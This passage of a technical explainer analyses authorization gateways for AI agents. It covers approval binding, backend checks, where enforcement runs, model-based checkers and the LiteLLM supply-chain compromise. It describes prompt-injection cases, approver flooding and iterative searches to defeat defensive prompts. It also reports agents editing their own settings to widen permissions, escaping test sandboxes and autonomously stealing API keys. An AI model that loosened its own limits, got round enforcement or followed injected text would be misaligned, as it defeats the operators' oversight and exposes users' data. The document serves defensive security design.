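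If the company runs two copies of the gateway with separate lists of nonces, each copy will accept a message that the other has already accepted. A thief with Dana's key can send messages as Dana. The gateway holds the same key and could produce her code too, so the records can't prove to an outsider that a request came from her. For companies that need such proof, Kodathala suggests signatures made with a private key that only the user holds.

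The signature still doesn't stop an injected call from using Dana's own permissions, so the company may want her to approve each refund as well.

### Approvals for a different action

A7 requires approvals to come from an authorized person over a channel that the agent can't write to. Asking for a "yes" in the agent's chat doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who can write in the chat can answer. In the same red-team exercise, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the unauthorized person who had requested the reset.

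A genuine approval can still be too vague. If Dana approves a refund of 20 euros and the system records only that she approved something in this session, the agent can change the amount to 2,000 before the call runs. European payment rules address this by linking the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents.

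They audited ten agent runtimes and could measure in eight whether the approved call was the one that ran. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for instance, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when work resumes, so somebody who can change that state can alter the refund after Dana has approved it. Five runtimes would run an approved call a second time if somebody restored an earlier state. The audit covers built-in approval features, and a developer can close several of these gaps with extra work.

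ASU closes these gaps by storing the call before it asks for approval. The gateway computes a digest of the stored call and shows Dana the details on her phone. If she approves, her phone signs a value that covers the digest and a nonce, and the gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them. HCP also ties an approval to one caller and one request. It checks the caller's permissions again just before the call runs, in case somebody withdrew them while Dana was deciding.

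#### What a signature shows

A valid signature, like HCP's approval code, shows that nobody has changed the request, not that Dana read or thought about it. In ASU, her phone signs the value without displaying it, so she has to rely on the page that describes the call.

It therefore matters who writes that page. Kodathala and colleagues tested a case in which a user asks an agent to send their boss a report, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's own description left out the copy, and all 15 language models acting as approvers accepted it. All 15 refused when the gateway generated the description from the call and included both recipients in the title. Over a wider set of cases, the gateway's description raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test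 material.

No people took part in these tests, so we can't tell from the figures how often Dana would notice the extra address. Repeated requests remain a problem even when the description is accurate. When an agent flooded a simulated human approver with requests, the attack succeeded against ASU 45% to 60% of the time.

### Backends that do more than the gateway approved

Even an approval for the exact call doesn't cover everything the call sets off. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this with the coding agent Claude Code and a command that saves a user's changes to a software project. The project contained a hook, a script that runs automatically before each save, which added every changed file to the save. In 9 of 20 runs, the save included a change the user had not meant to include. There was no attacker, and the agent ran the approved command word for word. Wang also built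 a signed token that ties an approval to the command, session and other recorded details, but it made no significant difference here because those details were all correct.

This violates A8, the assumption that the backend does only what the gateway authorized. The support company would have a similar problem if its mail server automatically forwarded a copy of each outgoing message to an outside archive. The company can check the server's settings for forwarding rules, and it can send test messages and compare the actual deliveries with the gateway's records.

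The backend should also keep its own access checks. If it accepts any request that carries the gateway's credential, an error in the connector or the policy can expose everything the credential can reach. The company can limit the damage by giving the gateway separate accounts for separate jobs. For example, an account that can only read tickets can't delete them, even if the gateway approves a deletion by mistake.

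A backend is also well placed to identify which file or record a request will touch, and it can check permission at the moment of use. In the HCP study's independent controller, for example, the gateway identifies the caller and verifies approvals, while the service identifies the resource and checks the caller's permissions. This controller did as well against the test violations as HCP, which makes these decisions centrally.

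A backend check has to cover every route to the operation. Railway's website already delayed deletion of stored data by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the API that the PocketOS agent used deleted the data immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay protects customers from a mistaken deletion even when the request carries a valid token and never passes through a gateway.

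Some designs require the backend to check for proof of the gateway's decision. In Faramesh, the component that carries out an action requires a signed permit for that exact action. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. The paper also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which under its own formula means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes this to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a claim that nothing can run without a permit.

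ASU has a similar option, in which the resource verifies a short-lived permit and accepts it only once. The support company then doesn't have to find every route to its mail server, because the server rejects any message without a permit. An ordinary mail server can't check these permits, so the company would probably need to put a small checking program directly in front of it and block all other connections.

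How much protection a backend check adds depends on where it gets its information. Suppose the gateway mistakes another employee for Dana and passes her name to the refund system. If the refund system only looks up what Dana may do, it will approve the refund too. It can catch the mistake only if it verifies for itself who made the request, for example by checking a signature made with a key that only Dana holds.

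## Where must enforcement run so that the agent cannot alter it?

A5 assumes that the agent cannot alter the enforcement components. An agent could break this assumption by editing the stored rules or interfering with the program that applies them. How hard that would be depends largely on where the rules are stored and where the program runs. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recounts developers' reports from 2026 that agents had escaped isolated test environments. Wherever the rules and program are placed, they must therefore now also withstand attacks by the agent itself.

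### Settings the agent can write to

Christodorescu and colleagues classify 11 attacks on agent products by the security principles each attack violated. They list tamper resistance as violated by two of the attacks in their summary table and by a third in their discussion. All 11 violated secure information flow, typically because an agent acted on text from an unknown source. They chose the attacks to illustrate different kinds of vulnerability, so these counts don't show how common tampering is.

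The clearest case of an agent changing its own security settings involved Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it could run without asking the developer. An injected instruction could make it add commands to the list and then run them without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that agents be unable to change such files and that a person approve any change. Their table also lists SpAIware as tampering, because ChatGPT relied on a memory that an attacker could write to. They don't explain what the attacker altered in the remaining case, an attack on the code editor Cursor.

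Harmful settings can also come from someone else's files. Kodathala cites a flaw in a popular coding agent that let malicious settings in a software project take effect when the agent opened the project.

An agent may loosen its own limits even when no attacker is involved. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studied Dispach, a runtime that keeps each agent's settings in one file and gives the agent a tool for changing them. One Dispach agent was asked to create a file but lacked permission to save anything in its user's home directory. It added that directory to its list of permitted locations and then saved the file.

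Hossain and Mahmud then gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna 12 requests that could lead it to change a protected setting, and ran each request six times. Half the requests named the change and half only described a goal. In one request, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and in five of six runs the model opened the agent's interface to the local network. The table shows how often the model saved a change to a protected setting.

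| Protection | Requests that described a goal | Requests that named the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt that forbade changes to the settings by name | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt that forbade the effects of such changes | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check inside the settings tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only when the request used similar vocabulary. The check in the tool compares the setting with a fixed list, so the wording of the request does not affect it. Across all tests of this check, GPT-5.6 Luna and a much smaller model tried to change a protected setting in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded. The rates are rough because each kind of request had only six wordings.

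The check stops even the owner from widening the limits through the settings tool, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message the agent is reading. The owner has to edit the file directly. The agent can also edit the file if it has a shell (a tool for running operating-system commands), and the check doesn't stop the agent from enabling one. Hossain and Mahmud therefore limit their guarantee to changes made through the settings tool, and advise against giving such an agent a shell.

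Some designs deliberately let the agent write rules. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a policy system enforced by the operating system, argues that most rules need details of the project or task that only the agent has. The design therefore requires that the agent's rules never weaken those from a higher authority. OBPE applies the same principle to rules written by the people who build agents. Dispach has no such rule for combining policies. Its check refuses any new value for five of the six protected settings because it can't always tell a narrower value from a wider one.

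### Four placements

To protect the rules from an agent with a shell, the company has to keep both the rules and the program that applies them where the shell can't reach them. The table compares four places to run enforcement.

| Where enforcement runs | What the agent must compromise to change the rules | What the gateway can see | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library in the agent's own process | Anything that lets it run code in that process or write to the policy file | Potentially everything the agent's software holds, including the conversation and earlier results | Very little delay and a few lines of configuration |
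| A separate process on the same machine | The operating system's barrier between the two, an account that can change the policy, or a flaw in the gateway | Each call, and any context that the agent's software sends with it | A second program to run and a local message for each call |
| A service on another machine | A credential for the gateway or its policy store, or a flaw in the gateway | Calls and replies that pass through it, and records it can look up itself | A network trip for each call and another server to keep running |
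| A separate virtual machine | The software that separates virtual machines, a credential, or a flaw in the gateway | The same as a service on another machine; the host also sees network traffic | More memory and another operating system to maintain |

#### A library in the agent's process

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of libraries that developers can add to an existing agent. Microsoft explained in May 2026 that the basic form of the toolkit runs its checks and audit log in the same process as the agent, meaning the same running program with the same area of memory.

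Microsoft's *Architecture*, part of the toolkit's documentation, puts the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, which runs the agent's code. The toolkit uses operating-system terms such as "kernel" and "rings" as metaphors. In an operating system, the processor prevents ordinary programs from accessing the kernel's memory, but Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application middleware that doesn't provide operating-system or hardware isolation.

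A library that checks calls inside the agent's own process may be enough for an agent with a few narrow tools. The support agent's model produces only text, and its three tools read tickets, look up accounts and send email. None of them can change the library. But if a developer adds a tool that runs Python code in the same process, or a plug-in from another company, it could replace the function that checks calls, because Python lets code replace functions that other code in the process uses. HCP's connectors also share a process with its policy engine, and *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* acknowledges that a malicious connector could change shared state.

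A shell normally starts a new process, so it can't access the library's memory as easily. But if it runs under the same account as the agent, it can probably rewrite the policy file or the library's code, and the change takes effect at the next start. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says that an agent able to run code might call tools directly, start other processes or modify its own environment. The paper describes the agent's confinement to the governed environment as "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

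For high-security use, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container, with the toolkit's checks inside it. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network connections while sharing the machine's operating system. The container helps protect the machine and other agents, but the checks still run in the same process as the agent they restrict. Microsoft also suggests using the operating system to stop a misbehaving agent, and copying the audit log to external storage that accepts only additions. Both measures can still work if the toolkit stops working.

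If a developer forgets to load policies, the toolkit allows every call by default, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". An agent that could delete its policy files before a restart might remove its limits the same way. If an error occurs during a policy check, however, the toolkit denies the call. Microsoft advises developers to use strict mode, which denies any call that no rule permits, and provides a command that shows which policies are in force.

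The toolkit's default configuration may let an agent change the rules. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a technical post from Microsoft, describes how agents earn a trust score of up to 1,000. By default, a score of 900 or more gives an agent full system access, including the ability to modify policies. The score depends partly on how well the agent has followed policy, so an agent that complies for long enough could gain the ability to change policy. An injected instruction could then use that ability. Organisations can change the thresholds and what each level allows, and the support company should reserve policy changes for people.

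#### A separate process on the same machine

The same toolkit can run in its own container beside the agent's, an arrangement called a sidecar. mosiddi describes a version in which the two containers exchange messages within one machine. Code in the agent's process can no longer replace the function that checks calls, because the operating system keeps the two processes' memory apart. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) also puts its policy engine in a sidecar, but claims only that this makes an attack on the agent less likely to compromise enforcement.

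The gateway's protection depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent and the gateway run under one account without containers, the agent's shell may be able to stop the gateway or edit its files. Separate accounts or containers prevent that unless the agent gains administrator rights on the machine.

A compromised agent can ignore a denial from any gateway that only returns a verdict, including a sidecar, so the support company would keep the mail credential in the sidecar's container. A network restriction is harder to add with a sidecar. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, a sidecar shares a network address with its agent, so an ordinary network rule can't allow the sidecar's outbound traffic while blocking the agent's.

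Enforcement can also run in the operating system's kernel, as in *ActPlane*. The kernel can observe which files, programs and connections a command uses, including those that a check on tool calls would miss. For example, it can stop the support agent from connecting to an unknown server, but it has no record of which customer opened the ticket.

#### A service on another machine

Kodathala argues that compromising a process also compromises any permission system inside it, and therefore puts aiAuthZ on a machine for which the agent holds no credentials. To change the policy, even an agent with full control of its own machine would have to obtain a credential or find a flaw in how the gateway handles requests.

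Running the gateway on a separate machine gives little protection if the agent can obtain a credential for it. Suppose the support company lets administrators log in to the gateway with a password that also works on the agent's machine. An agent that finds the password can change the email rule remotely. Many companies also keep their policies in a code repository and copy approved changes to the gateway automatically. A coding agent that can approve its own changes to that repository could rewrite a rule without contacting the gateway, so the company has to treat write access to the repository as access to the gateway.

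A remote gateway has less information than a library does. It receives the call and the identity attached to it, and it can look up the ticket itself, but it doesn't automatically receive the user's original request or the model's plan. The agent's software could send these, but an agent that has compromised that software could alter them before they reach the gateway.

The delay is usually small compared with the time the model takes. The 0.03 milliseconds that Kodathala reports covers the policy decision but not the company's network time. Kodathala also cites a system that looks up policies in a cloud registry, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. The model calls in the aiAuthZ tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so a 53-millisecond delay would add less than 5% to the fastest call. Over a job with 200 tool calls, it would add about 11 seconds. A gateway failure is more disruptive,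 because the agent then has to stop work or continue without checks.

#### A separate virtual machine

Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let an agent escape its container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the software that runs several of them on one physical host. An agent that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to escape.

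*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents full administrator rights inside virtual machines. An agent with those rights can disable any safeguard inside its machine, and the researchers saw agents rewrite their own code after failed attempts. The researchers therefore ran all containment controls, including the firewall and web proxy, on the host, with higher privileges than the agents had.

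The support company could use this arrangement by putting the agent in one virtual machine and the gateway in another. A firewall on the host would let the agent connect only to the gateway. The agent's emails would then have to pass through the gateway, which, unlike the firewall, can check whether they are going to the right customer. To change the rules, the agent would have to break through the hypervisor, obtain a credential or exploit a flaw in the gateway. The company would still have to trust the host and whoever administers it, unless the processor protects the gateway's memory from them.

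### The case for checks inside the agent

In-process enforcement remains attractive despite these weaknesses, partly because it is easy to adopt. mosiddi reports that adding the toolkit to an existing agent usually takes a few lines of configuration. A remote gateway may need connectors for each tool, a source of user identities and new network rules. A small company might never finish that work, in which case a library that checks most calls would protect it better.

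It is also fast. Microsoft reports a total overhead below 0.1 milliseconds for one agent in one process. For agents that communicate across a network, it reports 5 to 50 milliseconds per governed interaction, mostly from cryptography and network delay. Speed is a weaker argument than ease of adoption because these delays are small compared with the model's response time, though it matters more for software that makes many quick calls between model responses.

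Access to context is probably the best reason to keep some checks near the agent. Microsoft's introduction to its Agent Control Specification, an addition to the toolkit, criticizes some existing approaches for not specifying when in an agent's run to consult a policy or what state to collect. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes another runtime that developers can embed in an application, where permissions, memory and a record of events are available together. The paper claims that the runtime makes the agent's actions easier to control and inspect, but does not claim a formal safety guarantee.

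Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare six places to put a check. They find that checks nearer the resource have more power to enforce a decision but less context than checks nearer the model. In their worked example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant proposes an email.

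If the software that coordinates the agent has recorded where the text came from, a check there can connect the email to the invitation and refuse to send it because an untrusted source prompted it. A wrapper around the email tool sees only an outside recipient, so it can't distinguish this email from one that the user asked for. A gateway at the email service has the same difficulty, and without more information it must refuse all outside recipients or allow this one. But if the assistant sends the email without going through the coordinating software, only a check at the service is sure to catch it.

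Some of this context is available outside the agent's process. If the calendar's replies pass through the gateway, the gateway can record that the agent has read an invitation from outside the company during the session. It still can't determine whether the invitation caused the email, so it would have to block some harmless messages or ask the user.

The weakness of in-process enforcement therefore matters most when the library is the only check. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining layers. The support company could use a library to catch emails that untrusted text seems to have prompted, and keep the recipient rule and the mail credential in a gateway on another machine. An agent that disabled the library could then send the customer who opened the ticket a message that the library would have stopped, such as one that quotes an internal note, but it could not email anyone else.

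## Can a language model be one of the trusted components?

Most of the designs described so far keep the language model outside the trusted computing base (TCB), but some checks seem to need a model. A fixed rule can compare an email's recipient with the address on a ticket, but it can't easily detect whether the email reveals the substance of an internal note. Some systems therefore add a second model to screen content before the agent reads it or to check a call before it runs. Others have a model write the policy.

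### Where published work puts the model

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a TCB containing a language model can't support the guarantees that a deterministic one does. They contrast the language model with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as instructions. Memory defences can build on that bit because it works every time. A language model that refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy, as the Cedar team could for its model written in Lean. And because language models represent text internally as continuous numbers, attackers can use optimization methods to search for harmless-looking inputs that change the answer. The paper says that building provable defences on such a base is challenging and perhaps impossible.

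An attacker can change the text given to a model, and nobody can list all the texts that the model will misjudge. This is a larger part of the problem than randomness, since an operator can often make a model give the same answer to the same text.

Deterministic code can be wrong too. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a gate that limited an agent's deletions to one folder. A simple check of the file path would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete files through a symbolic link that led out of the folder. A check that first followed the link refused all 34. An engineer who finds such a flaw can remove it with a small change and confirm the repair with tests. Models are harder to repair this way. In another of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 ignored a forged deletion notice full of urgent headings in all 119 trials, but obeyed a calmly worded version in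 81% of trials.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, accepts two model-based checks inside the TCB. One screens text on its way to the agent. The other checks whether a call fits the user's goal, but only when fixed rules refer the call to it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness of these checks against attackers is "not yet characterized". They place the checks in the TCB only in their discussion of limitations, not in their formal list of its components, so a reader who compared designs by their lists would miss them. They also ask whether fixed rules and operating-system limits could make the second check unnecessary.

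*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its system prompt as part of the TCB. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation. The two statements are compatible under the survey's definition, which puts a component in the TCB if its compromise would undermine security. Somebody who replaced the support agent's weights could make it write misleading emails, but the gateway would still check every recipient, so the guarantee about recipients does not rely on the weights.

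A model can also have a purely advisory role. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a policy assistant that talks with users to clear up gaps in their requests, or decides when to show them a permission screen. Clearing up gaps leaves the decision with a person. Deciding when to show the screen is riskier, because if the model fails to show it, nobody makes the decision.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

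Suppose a checker misses each attempt with probability p, and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a checker misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. The chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. A miss rate of 0.1% cuts the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but it returns to 63% over 1,000 attempts, which anyone who can open a support ticket can probably make.

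Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the checker always gives the same answer to the same text, sending one message 100 times leaves the attacker's chance of success at 1%. If the attacker has 100 different wordings, exactly one of which works, trying them all is certain to succeed. An average miss rate of 1% can therefore mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of success over 100 attempts.

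Leong observed both repeated and scattered failures, though in agents rather than checkers. The agents' memory contained a forged instruction to delete files. Each agent saw 50 wordings of it, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash issued a call covering the protected folder in 28% of trials. All of these calls came from 16 wordings, which worked 88% of the time on average. GPT-5 nano issued such a call in 21 of 500 trials, spread over 17 wordings. An attacker would do best to change the wording against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but might succeed against GPT-5 nano just by trying repeatedly.

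Attackers can also learn from their failures. In another of Leong's tests, a language model generated variations on a forged record to get past a defensive prompt protecting GPT-4.1 mini. Within 62 queries, it found one that worked in three of five trials, and that text then worked on all 120 new tasks. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 5 found nothing that worked in 900 queries. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate a determined attacker will achieve.

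Christodorescu and colleagues describe a detector that asks a model to repeat a secret key while reading suspicious text, on the theory that a hijacked model will fail to do so. The detector was almost perfect against existing attacks. But the model reads the key and the attacker's text together, so an attack written for this detector can make the model return the key and still carry out the injected task.

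#### Limits on retries

If an attacker gets only three attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the total chance of success is at most 3% by the union bound, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the company also closes an account after the first attempt it detects, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a 1% chance.

These limits apply to a single account. An attacker may open others, or practice on a private copy if the checker is a publicly available model. The company's risk also depends on the total number of attempts by all attackers. A hundred people making one independent attempt each have the same 63% chance of producing at least one breach. Strict limits also harm innocent customers when the checker makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tickets, a company with 1,000 such tickets a day would close about ten customers' accounts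 daily.

A second checker would help a great deal if its misses were independent of the first one's. Two checkers that each miss 1% of attacks would then both miss only 0.01%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one through. Zou and colleagues argue that their filters examine different features, such as the source of a text, its wording and the history of the conversation, so getting past one does not help with the next. They leave most of the testing to future work. Two language models trained on similar text might well be fooled by the same message.

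### Models that write the policy

A good policy often depends on the task, and users can't be expected to write one for every request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only enough access to GitLab to open that issue and write in its comment box. A model could produce this policy from the user's sentence, and an ordinary policy engine could then enforce it.

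Suppose the user next asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent needs a different policy. The model has already read the issue, which a stranger may have written. If it drafts the new policy, an instruction injected in the issue could cause it to grant more access than the summary needs. Erasing the model's context first prevents this, but also erases its earlier work. Another approach is to give the policy writer only trusted text. CaMeL, an agent design that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, does this for its plans by deriving them from the user's own request.

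A policy writer's mistakes follow a different pattern from a checker's because a policy returns the same result for every identical call, and a person can read it before it takes effect. If the support company has a model draft its email rule once and an engineer reviews the draft, the attacker doesn't get a new chance with each ticket. This advantage disappears if a model writes a new policy for every ticket and nobody reads it. If each policy has an independent 1% chance of containing a dangerous error, the chance of at least one in 100 tickets is again 63%.

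### A filter that needs no model

An experiment in Leong's paper compared letting agents judge for themselves which of several conflicting instructions to obey with enforcement outside the model. It ran 4,500 trials (3,750 attacks and 750 harmless requests) on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five families of attack and five levels of defence. Attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time without a defence and 0.0% of the time under full enforcement, with an upper confidence limit of 0.5%.

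The zero came from a simple filter that used source labels assigned in advance to block instructions from the wrong sources before the model was called. The result therefore didn't depend on how well the model could recognise an attack. Full enforcement also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool. A support company with this filter would refuse a supervisor's genuine refund requests along with an attacker's.

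A later test in the same paper used a more selective gate, which checked signatures on records and limited deletions to a permitted folder. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. It also let at least one deletion through in 120 of 150 legitimate requests, or 144 of 150 when the models were allowed longer answers. But when validly signed records contained an attacker's request to delete something inside the permitted folder, the agents did so in 31 of 42 trials. The gate had applied its rules correctly, but they could not distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the attacker had induced.

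### The case for letting a model judge

The best argument for a model-based checker is that it can compare an action with the user's request. If the user asked only for a summary, a fixed rule would still allow a deletion as long as the action and the file were permitted, while a model could flag it.

There is some evidence that models can resist false claims of authority when told to look for them. Leong gave ten models a forged record and told them to check for such claims before acting on it. Seven of the ten then deleted no files, including GPT-5.5, which had deleted files in all 150 trials without the instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done so in 133. Every trial used the same record, so the results show how consistently the models respond to one attack, not how well they would handle others.

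The result also depends heavily on how the instruction is phrased. In a follow-up with ten versions of the record, GPT-4.1 mini expressed suspicion in 141 of 150 trials under one instruction and made six deletions. Under a longer instruction, which ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, it expressed no suspicion and deleted files in all 150. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never deleted anything in these tests, but it called a harmless maintenance note suspicious in all 150 trials under the first instruction. Behaviour can also vary under the same model name. Under matched conditions, GPT-4.1 obeyed the attacker in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 1 of 126 on another. A company that uses a checker would have to test it with the company's own prompt, on harmless messages as well as attacks, and repeat the tests as the service changes.

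### A model that can only refuse

The company can use a model's judgement without making its existing guarantees depend on it. If the gateway carries out a call only when the fixed rules permit it and the model approves it, the model can block calls but can't add any to those the rules permit.

The table compares this with other ways of combining the two. In the second row, the rules permit some calls outright (P) and refer others to the model (E).

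| Arrangement | Calls that run | If the model approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| The model can only refuse | R ∩ M | R |
| The rules refer some calls to the model | P ∪ (E ∩ M) | P ∪ E |
| The model can overrule a refusal | R ∪ M | Every call |
| The model decides alone | M | Every call |

AgentKernel's check on calls resembles the second row, with further limits around it. An agent's permissions are the intersection of what its developer, its operator and the current context allow. Zou and colleagues say that policy can deny within this limit "but never grant beyond it". The operating system separately restricts which files and network addresses a tool can reach. If the model wrongly approves a call, these restrictions still limit the damage, but there is no longer any assurance that the call matches the user's wishes.

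In the support company, the fixed rule would still limit email to the ticket's customer even if an attacker had completely deceived the checker. For this to work, the checker must have no credentials, no tools and no way to edit the rules, because it reads the attacker's text and may follow it. The gateway should accept only "approve" or "refuse" from the checker. Letting the checker edit calls would be riskier, because even removing a field can change what a backend does.

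Even if a checker can only reject replies, an attacker might write tickets that make it reject every one, leaving customers without answers. Rejections that the attacker can see may also leak private data, as in Dongol's examples.

The checker is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) only for claims that depend on it. The claim that email goes only to the ticket's customer does not depend on the checker, but the claim that no email gives customers fraudulent bank details does, unless a fixed rule on content covers that too. For a claim that depends on the checker, the company can offer a measured reduction in risk but no guarantee.

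The boundary can also move without anyone intending it. If the checker seems good at spotting suspicious addresses, someone may relax the recipient rule and let the agent write to anyone. R then includes every address, and the claim about recipients also depends on the model. Before relaxing a rule, the company should work out what the agent could do if the checker approved everything.

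## What is lost when the gateway itself is compromised?

A6 assumes that nobody has compromised the enforcement components, their host, their keys or their suppliers. Suppose this is false at the support company, and an attacker can run code on the gateway's machine with the gateway's own access. The attacker then has:

- The stored credentials. The gateway keeps the passwords for the mail server and the customer database. The attacker can copy them and log in from elsewhere, so A1 fails too, because calls can now reach the backends without passing through the gateway.
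- All the traffic. Replies reach the gateway before it removes card numbers and other fields, so the attacker sees more than the agent does.
- The power to decide. The attacker can approve, change or refuse any call, for instance by adding a hidden copy to every outgoing email. Replies can change too, so the attacker can plant instructions for the agent in any ticket. In aiAuthZ, where the gateway holds a copy of each user's secret key, the attacker could also send messages in Dana's name.
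- The log. The attacker can delete entries or write false ones.

None of this requires changing the email rule. If an engineer tested the rule by having the agent write to a stranger, the gateway would block the message, even while the attacker was using the copied password to send whatever they liked.

### Why central control also centralizes loss

Before the company had a gateway, each of its agents might have held its own password. Suppose there are 20 agents, and each password has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. The company then loses an average of 20 × 5% = 1 password a year. If it moves all 20 to a gateway with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in that exposes them all, the average falls to 20 × 1% = 0.2. But the chance of losing all 20 in the same year rises to 1%, from practically zero if thefts of separate passwords were independent.

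The average improves only if the gateway is harder to break into than an agent's machine. The gateway may not keep that advantage, because a machine that holds 20 passwords gives attackers a better reason to try.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM, the open-source model gateway mentioned earlier, stores a company's keys for AI providers, controls what each user may do, and routes their requests. The support company's gateway sits between an agent and its tools instead, but it too both stores credentials and checks permissions.

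On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on the Python Package Index, a public library from which developers install software. According to the project's incident report, *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the gateway's main server file. The code searched for passwords and keys in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), and for login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled the project's own.

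The attackers probably got in through another supplier. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. A criminal group released a poisoned version of Trivy on March 19. LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically, which let the group steal the tokens LiteLLM used for publishing. The malicious code never entered LiteLLM's source repository, so a customer who reviewed the source would have found nothing wrong.

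Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM reports that they appeared at 10:39 UTC and that the Python Package Index quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the same figure on behalf of LiteLLM's management and add that the files were completely removed by 16:00. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. Kodathala's figure of 47,000 downloads also covers three hours. LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems. A company deciding whether to replace its passwords should use this longest window, ending at 16:00, because replacing passwords unnecessarily does less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

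LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was safe because it uses fixed versions of its components. But if the support company had built its own gateway that day without specifying a version, the thieves could have stolen any mail password in the gateway's environment variables.

Estimates of the damage came in August. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of stolen files and linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset, but stressed that they were exposed, not confirmed as breached. Many files in the archive don't include an owner's name, so some organisations may not know that they lost anything.

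The files that Hudson Rock linked to companies came from build machines, which test and package software automatically. The estimates therefore show how far one bad release can spread, but not how many working gateways lost their keys.

### Flaws in gateways and searches for exposed ones

An attacker can also get in through a flaw in a genuine release. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two that the security company Check Point found in LiteLLM. One let any user, even one with a read-only account, reach the administrators' functions, replace their credentials and make the gateway run outside code. The other let a user redirect the gateway's requests, with the AI provider keys attached, to another server. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. ITPro calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives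 their severity scores as 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10, which are high and medium.

That update did not fix everything. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes a flaw in versions before 1.84.0 that let attackers bypass authentication. The security company Wiz set up decoy systems and saw attackers target LiteLLM on them.

Attackers have also automated the search for gateways. On the AWS Security Blog, Amazon's CJ Moses reports that between October 3 and November 5, 2026, the company's network of decoy servers, MadPot, captured requests from AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security by attempting break-ins. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their keys, tested them and put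 the working ones in a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls they needed to continue the search. Their records list hundreds of targets, including LiteLLM gateways, though Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

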